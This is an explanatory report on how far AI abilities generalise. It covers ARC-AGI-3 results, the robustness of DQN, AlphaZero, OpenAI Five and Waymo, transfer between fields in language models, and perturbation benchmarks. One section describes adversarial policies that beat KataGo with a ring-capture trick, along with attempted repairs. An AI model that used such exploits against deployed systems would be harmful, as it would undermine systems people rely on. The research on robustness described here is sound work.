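Other companies soon caught up. By 17 November, ARC Prize's table listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The table doesn't show which harness produced each score, but it evidently includes adapter results, because it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. The later scores therefore shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

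Scores on the grid puzzles turn out to be a poor guide to scores on the games:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have almost the same score on the grid puzzles, but their scores on the games differ by 70 points. Different harnesses may explain some of this gap. The games may also require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and remembering, or some developers may have trained their models more heavily on grid puzzles. In any of these cases, a score above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

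The same doubt applies to the games themselves. A developer could generate thousands of small games without instructions and train a model to explore them efficiently. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude systems prepared in this way, but it can't inspect the companies' training data. Such training could explain how fast scores rose and how many companies reached the top within weeks, but so could a general improvement in reasoning and memory. ARC Prize also acknowledges a small risk of leaks, because testing a commercial model means sending the unpublished games to its maker's servers.

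Practice and learning are hard to separate here, because practice might teach a general method. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. A model that learned to do this from thousands of practice games would still have to discover the rules of each new one. Its score would then reflect real learning within this family of games, not just memorisation, but would not show that it can learn equally well in a messy office or a laboratory, where it had not practised the format.

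Evidence from outside the games is mixed. Astra scored 61 on the version of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use at launch, the same as Sol, Live Science reports. It did worse than Sol on tests of customer service and of reasoning across long documents. OpenAI's own results show gains in several specialist fields. If Astra's ability to learn had improved as much everywhere as its ARC-AGI-3 score did, its score on a broad index should have risen too. However, a score based mostly on familiar kinds of task might not rise when a model gets better at learning new ones.

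### Why saturation isn't proof of AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result "a major milestone worth celebrating" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each game also has a fixed goal and a clear end, unlike most real work. ARC Prize says it had warned at launch, before Astra's result, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

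ARC Prize builds each version of its test to expose the remaining gap between people and AI, then replaces it when systems close that gap. This wider approach makes it harder to define when AI has reached AGI. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), the field could declare AGI when ARC Prize runs out of gaps to test. Under this standard, a single test can show that a system is not AGI but cannot establish that it is.

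ARC Prize had already begun work on a fourth version in March 2026 and planned a fifth. After Astra's launch it said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. On 20 November its results table still covered only three versions. A new format would be most informative on the day of its release, before developers had time to prepare for it. The first two times ARC Prize changed the format or raised the difficulty, leading models' scores fell to 3% or less.

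## Did the large companies' game-playing and robot systems work outside their training conditions?

Before the rise of language models, companies based many of their claims about general AI on robots and game-playing programs. These systems often performed very well under their training conditions. Researchers, players and sometimes the companies themselves then changed the conditions, for example by moving an object on the screen or playing moves that no sensible opponent would choose. Some systems failed badly, while others kept working after changes that their makers had prepared them for.

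### One method, 49 networks

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play 1980s Atari games from the screen pixels, the list of available moves and the score. It estimated how many points each move would eventually lead to, and usually chose the move with the highest estimate. Training corrected these estimates using the points DQN earned. DQN also stored old episodes and practised on samples from them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN did much worse without this replay.

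DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of the 49 games DeepMind tried. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, DQN exceeded 75% in more than half of the games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says DQN equalled humans on 49 games, which is more than DeepMind's announcement claimed. The textbook adds that DQN struggled with games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player goes for long stretches without earning points.

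Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN a "general purpose learning agent". That fairly describes the method, because DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games. But it trained a separate network for each game. According to *Learning to Play*, a network trained for one game could not play another well.

DeepMind's AlphaZero applied one method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network takes in a position, gives each move a probability and estimates the game's final result. These outputs guide a search through possible lines of play. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network's outputs to match the moves selected by the search and the results of the games.

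Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules but no human games to learn from. They then played 100 games against a leading program in each field:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 |

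Stockfish and Elmo contained years of hand-tuned knowledge about their games, so these results are strong evidence that the method was general. Chess and shogi also suit this kind of network less well than Go does, because their rules vary across the board and some pieces can move its whole length. But Silver and colleagues again trained a separate copy for each game and had to design a way to represent each game's board and moves.

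AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out where each move leads. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, learns its own model of the game instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero turns the screen or board into an internal description and predicts the result of each move it considers. MuZero achieved the best results yet on Atari games and, like AlphaZero, was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi. The system needed less built-in knowledge of each game, but DeepMind still trained it separately on each one.

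### Small changes to Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C, a DeepMind successor to DQN, on the standard layout. They then changed the layout and tested A3C without any further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules about how objects affect one another and uses them to plan. These are the average scores, rounded:

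| Change | A3C, screen only | A3C, with object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Block of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C had learned what to do in the standard game without learning how the paddle controls the ball. Their evidence is weaker than the table suggests. They trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, while DeepMind had trained each of its networks from 2015 on 50 million. They also didn't report A3C's score on the standard game, so nobody can tell how far the score fell when they moved the paddle. Their own system also had an advantage because it received a ready-made list of objects instead of raw pixels.

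Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss, because the researchers trained both systems until neither improved further. During training, bricks of six colours earned a point, bricks of two other colours lost a point, and their positions were random. For the test, the researchers put all the bricks that earned points on one side and all those that lost points on the other. A player who had learned what the colours meant would aim for the side that earned points. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 when given object information. Scores varied widely from game to game, but the result supports the claim that A3C hadn't learned what earned it points.

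Kansky and colleagues say people have no trouble with such variations, though they didn't test any people. Their assumption is safe when the paddle is slightly higher, but probably not when the player has to juggle three balls.

### OpenAI Five and the public

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, in which each player controls a hero with its own powers. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, learned the game by playing against itself. OpenAI reported that at a public event in August 2018, the human team won the third game after the audience deliberately picked awkward heroes for OpenAI Five. Later that month, the system lost to two teams at The International, the game's biggest annual tournament.

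The rules had also shaped how the bots played. In earlier matches, extra couriers (creatures that deliver items) kept bringing the bots healing supplies, so their heroes could keep attacking when wounded heroes would normally have to retreat. OpenAI had been training the bots with the usual single courier for only six days when it wrote about the tournament, though it didn't think the change had caused the losses.

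In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning champions, in two games in a row. The Register (2019) pointed out that both teams had to choose from 17 heroes instead of the full 115. That allows about 4.9 million ways to pick the two teams, compared with about 19 quadrillion for the full set. The win shows that the bots could beat the best human team at a much smaller version of the game.

OpenAI then let anyone play against the bots for four days, partly to find out whether people could exploit them. It already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier bot for one-on-one games. The new bots won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). One team was responsible for ten of the losses, and three other teams won three games in a row. These teams may have found a weakness, or they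 may just have been very good. The bots were robust against nearly all the people who played them, but the games still used restricted rules.

In April, OpenAI Five could also play alongside human teammates, which it hadn't trained to do. In training, copies of the same system controlled all the heroes. OpenAI had expected playing with humans to need special training and was "very surprised" by how well it worked.

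### The robot hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained networks entirely in simulation and then used them to control a real five-fingered hand. No simulation matches reality exactly, so this move is a distribution shift. To prepare for it, the OpenAI team began training in one simulated setting and had the software widen the range of conditions, such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers, whenever the network did well. The network had a memory, which let it adjust to the conditions it encountered.

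The method worked well enough for the real hand to turn a real cube. In demonstrations, the hand also kept going when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which they had simulated. But it solved only 60% of scrambles that needed 15 rotations and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. If every rotation is equally likely to succeed, a failure rate of about 6% per rotation is enough to reduce the chance of completing 26 in a row to 20%.

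Gary Marcus objected that the word "solving" in the title was misleading. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the neural network learned only how to turn them. He also pointed out that the cube contained sensors and that the hand usually failed on hard scrambles. He was right about the title, since many readers would assume the network had learned to solve the puzzle. His objections matter less for robustness, because the network was trained only on simulated cubes and often succeeded in handling a real one.

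### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a free Go program that trains in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies.

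Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. They blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained another adversary against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it all. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

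The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trick to beat several other top Go programs.

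KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but after more training it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this repair and two others. Each time, they trained a new attacker:

| Repair | New attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
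|---|---|---|
| More practice from hand-picked ring positions | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The first two repairs worked well against the attacks used in the program's training. More search also helped. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps of search won only 4% at 4,096, although another attacker, trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536. The attacker in the first row found a trick that didn't depend on rings. The third repair tested whether the weakness came from the type of network, and the result suggests that it didn't. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

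Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find them equally easy to defend against, and a novice can quickly learn how. The Go programs had to learn each variation almost separately, which suggests they never acquired the general idea of a ring in danger.

This evidence concerns KataGo's worst-case performance. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Someone who uses it to analyse ordinary games still gets superhuman advice. A weakness like this matters much more in fields where people have a reason to look for it, such as fraud detection or automated trading, because average performance doesn't reveal it.

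### One network for hundreds of tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks. They converted text, images, button presses and robot movements into one kind of sequence, which the network learned to continue much as a language model continues text. The same network could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, whereas no single copy of DQN or AlphaZero could do all three.

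Gato got at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. The expert was usually the specialised AI system that had produced the training examples, so a score of 50% could be well below what a person would achieve. DeepMind also needed hundreds of these specialised systems before it could train Gato.

To test whether this training helped with new tasks, Reed and colleagues held back four tasks and then gave the network a limited number of examples of each. Earlier training helped with most of them, but not with the Atari game *Boxing*, perhaps because its images looked so unlike the rest of the data. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which describes a similar system, says its authors knew of no work that had shown transfer from one domain to another. Gato could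 do many kinds of task, but there was little evidence that this made it better at unfamiliar kinds.

*RoboCat* (2023) used Gato's approach for robot arms. DeepMind trained RoboCat on 240 tasks and fine-tuned it on 13 more. It needed between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations for each new real-world task, and could then practise the task by itself and add the results to its training data. This way of learning is useful in a factory, where a robot may repeat a job for months, but a person usually needs only a few demonstrations.

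Later systems were built on models that already contained a lot of general knowledge. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent that uses the company's Gemini model to follow instructions in 3D video games. DeepMind reported that the agent completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and also did better in games it hadn't trained on. This is better evidence of transfer than Gato's results, because the agent played the new games without retraining. But the new games still used a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, and DeepMind acknowledged that the agent had a short memory and struggled with long tasks.

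### Unfamiliar homes and city streets

Homes are hard for robots because every kitchen has a different layout and different objects. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, where the robot put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms. It did better when trained on data from more homes, and with about 100 homes it came close to a version that had also trained in the test homes. It still made mistakes, and the company chose the chores, so the experiment shows that the robot's skills transferred to new rooms, but not that it could do whatever household job it was given.

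Self-driving cars have a much longer public record. Researchers at Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, but serious crashes are hard to hide, and companies have to report them to US regulators.

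That record applies only where Waymo operates. At the time, it offered rides in parts of a few American cities that it had mapped in detail, and its cars could ask remote staff for guidance. These limits help make the service safe by keeping the conditions of use close to those of training, but they don't prevent every change. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, which was a reasonable plan for one broken light. But with thousands of lights out at once, the cars sent so many confirmation requests to remote staff that some waited in the road and blocked traffic.

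### What do companies gain from breadth?

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, shows how much a narrow system can achieve. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 blind test, its typical prediction was about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

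DeepMind designed AlphaFold around facts about proteins. For example, the network compares related proteins from many species, because parts that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so biologists know which parts to check. It isn't useful outside molecular biology, but that doesn't count against it, because DeepMind never claimed it was and its users don't need it to be.

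A company has good reason to build a specialized system when it can define a valuable problem precisely, collect data on it and check the answers. A broad system is more useful when the company can't predict what users will ask for, or when a job combines many kinds of task. It also lets the company spread the cost of training over many products, and it may need less data for each new task if its earlier training transfers.

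Companies can combine specialist and general training. *SEAgent* (2025) describes AI agents that learn to operate computer programs by trial and error. An agent trained on all the programs at once did worse than agents that each specialised in one. The researchers then trained specialists first, used their successful attempts to teach a single general agent, and let that agent practise on all the programs. It beat the specialists' combined score. In this case, training on many programs helped only after specialists had produced good examples for the general agent to learn from, much as they had for Gato.

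## Does ability in one field carry over to others in language models?

To find out whether ability in one field carries over to others, some researchers compare the scores of many already trained language models, and find that a model that does well on one test usually does well on the rest. Others train a model in one field and test it in another, and find that some skills carry over while others barely do.

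### How researchers find a common factor

Take four invented models, listed from smallest to largest, with these scores in percent:

| Model | Law | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they move exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. In this table, the correlation is 0.89 between law and maths, 0.76 between law and coding, and 0.39 between maths and coding.

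Principal component analysis puts the tests on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Here that sum gives the tests roughly equal weights, ranks the models from A to D, and accounts for 79% of the variation. A second component accounts for the other 21%. It contrasts maths with coding, because B is better at maths, and C at coding, than their overall levels suggest. Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each.

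Neither method explains why the tests agree. The first component in this table might be a general ability, but it might equally be model size, since ranking the models by size gives the same order.

### How strong is the common factor?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors explained the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension (33% of the variation), prediction of ordinary text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, although a second method sorted the tasks into much the same groups.

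A larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a much stronger common factor across 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. A weaker second factor covered knowledge and reading. The choice of tests may have strengthened the general factor, because nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. A model that handled the MMLU format well would have gained on most of the tests. Ilić and Gignac don't call their factor artificial general intelligence because none of the tests measured spatial ability.

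*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers newer and harder benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variation in scores, and the second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all Claude models from Anthropic, which explains the title, and the bottom five all came from OpenAI. Epoch filled in many missing scores with estimates based on similar cases, which may have made the benchmarks seem to agree more than they do.

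In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on one benchmark therefore predicts its scores in other categories almost as well as its scores in the same category.

### Shared ability or shared resources?

A language model may score well in several fields without any transfer between them. Some models have more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), more training text and more computing power than others, and these could raise every score. Similarly, a student whose parents pay for tutors in every subject will probably do well in both French and chemistry, even if learning French does nothing for her chemistry.

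Model size explains part of the correlation between tasks. In Kearns's analysis of 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of size. Size also accounted for a little under half of the variation in the dominant factor, so that factor isn't just a proxy for size. The remaining correlation may not reflect a shared ability, though, because models of the same size can also differ in data quality and training length.

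Release dates also account for some of the correlation between scores, since newer models beat older ones on almost everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. Adjusting every score for the model's release date reduced this to 77%. The choice of models and tests can affect the result even more. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese models, covered 22 kinds of ability and found that scores in a field such as language predicted reasoning scores poorly.

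Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a strong common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

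### Training in one field and testing in another

Experiments can separate these explanations, because the researcher controls what the model practises. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on maths problems alone. One copy imitated worked solutions written by a larger model, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Another wrote its own solutions and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. These are the average scores on three groups of four tests:

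| Type of test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning, such as conversation | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average don't support it.)

Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved other kinds of reasoning. On tasks with little reasoning, however, imitation more than halved the average score, while reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues think this is because imitation pushes the model towards someone else's wording at every step, whereas reinforcement learning builds on what the model already does. In line with this, the model's next-word probabilities moved further from the original after imitation. But one of their measures of change inside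 the model was nearly the same after both kinds of training on the tasks with little reasoning, where the scores differed most, so internal change can't fully explain the difference.

Some of the gains may also have come from the model simply learning to answer questions, since it had originally been trained mainly to continue text. Its score on a planning test rose from 11% to at least 65% under every method. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. After a small model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, its score rose from 13% to 65% on one general maths test, but only from 83% to 88% on GSM8K, where it already gave its answers in the right format. Imitation alone left the GSM8K score at 82%, so the modest but genuine gain came from reinforcement learning.

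### Which skills carry over?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems from a single field, then tested each copy in four fields. The logic problems were all of one kind, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
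|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training improved maths almost as much as maths training did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already absorbed a lot of maths from its original training text, and that practice at reasoning in any field helped it use that maths rather than learn new maths. Logic and puzzles were probably rarer in the original text, and the model improved at them mainly when it practised them directly.

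Questions on the science test have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model began at about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Maths training raised its score to 20% and logic training raised it to 22%. Both scores are still below the level of guessing, so these gains aren't good evidence that any scientific reasoning carried over. Puzzle training raised the score to 29%, slightly above that level.

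*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found lopsided transfer, but in a different direction. In nine of its 12 pairings of a training field with a different test field, the trained model did better than the original. Maths was the most useful field to train on, but training in other fields didn't give the model the precision that maths requires. Skill at SQL, a language for querying databases, was the hardest to acquire through training in other fields. The direction of transfer therefore seems to depend on the model and its earlier training, so developers can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another.

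Later work has weakened the contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that training a model to imitate long worked solutions often lowers its scores in other fields at first, then raises them as training continues, so researchers who stop early see only the fall. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that imitating a suitable mixture of solutions can match or beat reinforcement learning with the same number of training samples. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that poor transfer may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than a limit of imitation itself.

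In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on maths preserved a more balanced set of skills than imitation did, but produced only small gains outside maths. Overall, the evidence falls somewhere between Epoch's two worlds, with real transfer between some fields and very little between others.

### Why models become jagged

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored. A program can easily check millions of answers to maths and coding problems, so developers can give a model far more practice at these than at tasks such as writing a tactful letter of condolence. The practice only partly transfers, so the gap in ability between the two kinds of task grows.

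*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this more directly. Training that rewarded answers accepted by a checking program improved maths and coding, but the gains in open-ended conversation soon levelled off. The researchers then trained on ordinary chat requests using a reward model, a second model that estimates how much people would like a reply. Conversation improved further, and maths and coding improved nearly as much as with maths training. A developer can therefore reduce some of the unevenness by changing the reward. However, AI judges measured the gain in conversation, so it may partly reflect what those judges favour.

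Training budgets are another possible cause. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a developer divides a fixed amount of training among abilities. Giving more to one ability leaves less for the others, unless they share enough structure that training one also helps the others. The model is a theory of how training works and is not based on measurements of a real system.

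*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) measured real systems on eight abilities. They were strongest at factual knowledge, language and social cognition. Their weakest areas included planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. A likely reason is that internet text is full of facts and conversations, but people rarely write down that a cup is still in the cupboard after someone shuts the door. This is a likelier explanation than checkable rewards, which can't explain the whole pattern because social cognition has few checkable answers.

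All the systems had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses, though some were better overall. A weakness that all systems share doesn't show up in a general factor. If every model in the invented table scored 20 points lower in coding, the correlations between the tests would stay the same.

Uneven ability causes the most trouble when users can't predict it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which management consultants did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar.

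### Learning after release

Developers can't teach a model everything it will need to know, such as how a particular office files its invoices. Companies normally stop adjusting a model's parameters when they release it, so it has to learn such things without further changes to them.

Within a session, a model can learn from whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. GPT-6 Astra's progress within ARC-AGI-3 games also came from this kind of learning. Such learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is lost when the session ends unless the software saves it.

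Software can save information as notes and give them to the model next time. This partly makes up for the weakness behind GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. Notes work well for a rule such as "invoices over £500 need two signatures", as long as the model identifies the rule as worth recording and retrieves it later. They help less with skills that are hard to put into words, such as spotting a forged signature. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat memory and learning as separate faculties. Notes illustrate the difference, because a model can store an instruction without getting better at carrying it out.

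Further training can build such skills, but it can also damage existing ones. After Yang and colleagues trained a model on science, it scored 38% on their science test. Training it on maths next lowered that score to 25%. When they taught maths first and science second, the model scored 41% in science. Compared with training on each subject alone, training on maths, science and logic together raised the science and logic scores but slightly lowered the maths score.

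Mixing old and new material therefore partly prevents forgetting, but the developer has to keep the old material and train the model on it again whenever the model learns something new, whereas a person can take up maths without repeating a science course. Further training can also affect how safely a model behaves. Ren and colleagues found that safety got worse as reasoning improved, so a company whose model kept learning from its customers would also need to keep testing the model's behaviour.

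### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described two hypothetical students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably goes on to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but even more so.

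The amount of data that models need supports his view. By common estimates, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as much text. The ratio overstates the difference, because the model covers far more subjects than any child, and the child also learns from sight and touch and starts with a brain shaped by evolution.

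Yang and colleagues' logic experiment fits his comparison closely. The model went through 5,000 problems 15 times, making eight attempts at each problem every time, or 600,000 attempts in all. Its score on that kind of problem rose from 21% to 98%, but its score on the more varied puzzles rose by only three percentage points. But the model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and larger models may transfer more.

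People also transfer skills between fields less well than the comparison implies. In 2017, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training and found little or no benefit in unrelated fields when the studies had proper control groups. Logic training that doesn't make a model better at puzzles is similar to a chess course that doesn't improve a child's maths.

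The best evidence against Sutskever's claim comes from learning within a session. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, though it may have practised on similar ones, and Gemini needed only a few hundred pages to start translating Kalamang. His claim is therefore much stronger for learning that changes a model's parameters than for learning from text supplied during a session. Most jobs take months to learn and involve both facts that can be written down and skills that come only with practice. A fair comparison would give a model and a group of new employees the same documents, feedback and time, then test them on work that neither had seen.

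## Do high scores survive when the questions are changed?

Ability only partly carries over from one field to another, so a high benchmark score might also depend on the exact questions in the benchmark. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes models that plainly fail a task from models that seem adequate but become unstable when the task changes slightly. Perturbation tests, which look for this instability, have found a good deal of it, but some of the most famous results depended partly on weak statistics or faulty questions.

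### One problem in four versions

Here is an invented school problem with three alterations:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. She packs them in bags of 3. How many bags does she fill? | 9 |
| New names | Omar picks 12 pears on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. He packs them in bags of 3. How many bags does he fill? | 9 |
| New numbers | Maya picks 18 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday. She packs them in bags of 4. How many bags does she fill? | 12 |
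| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus "Three of the apples are smaller than the rest." | 9 |

A model that relies on familiar wording may get the version with Omar and his pears wrong. A model that has memorised the answer will still answer 9 when the numbers change, although a wrong answer there could also come from an arithmetic error. The last version tests whether the model uses only the relevant facts, and a model that wrongly subtracts the three small apples will answer 8.

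### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, mostly small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), along with OpenAI models such as GPT-4o.

Changing the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new versions, which could mean that the originals had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o's score barely dropped on the new versions. Adding a single irrelevant clause caused by far the largest drops, of up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

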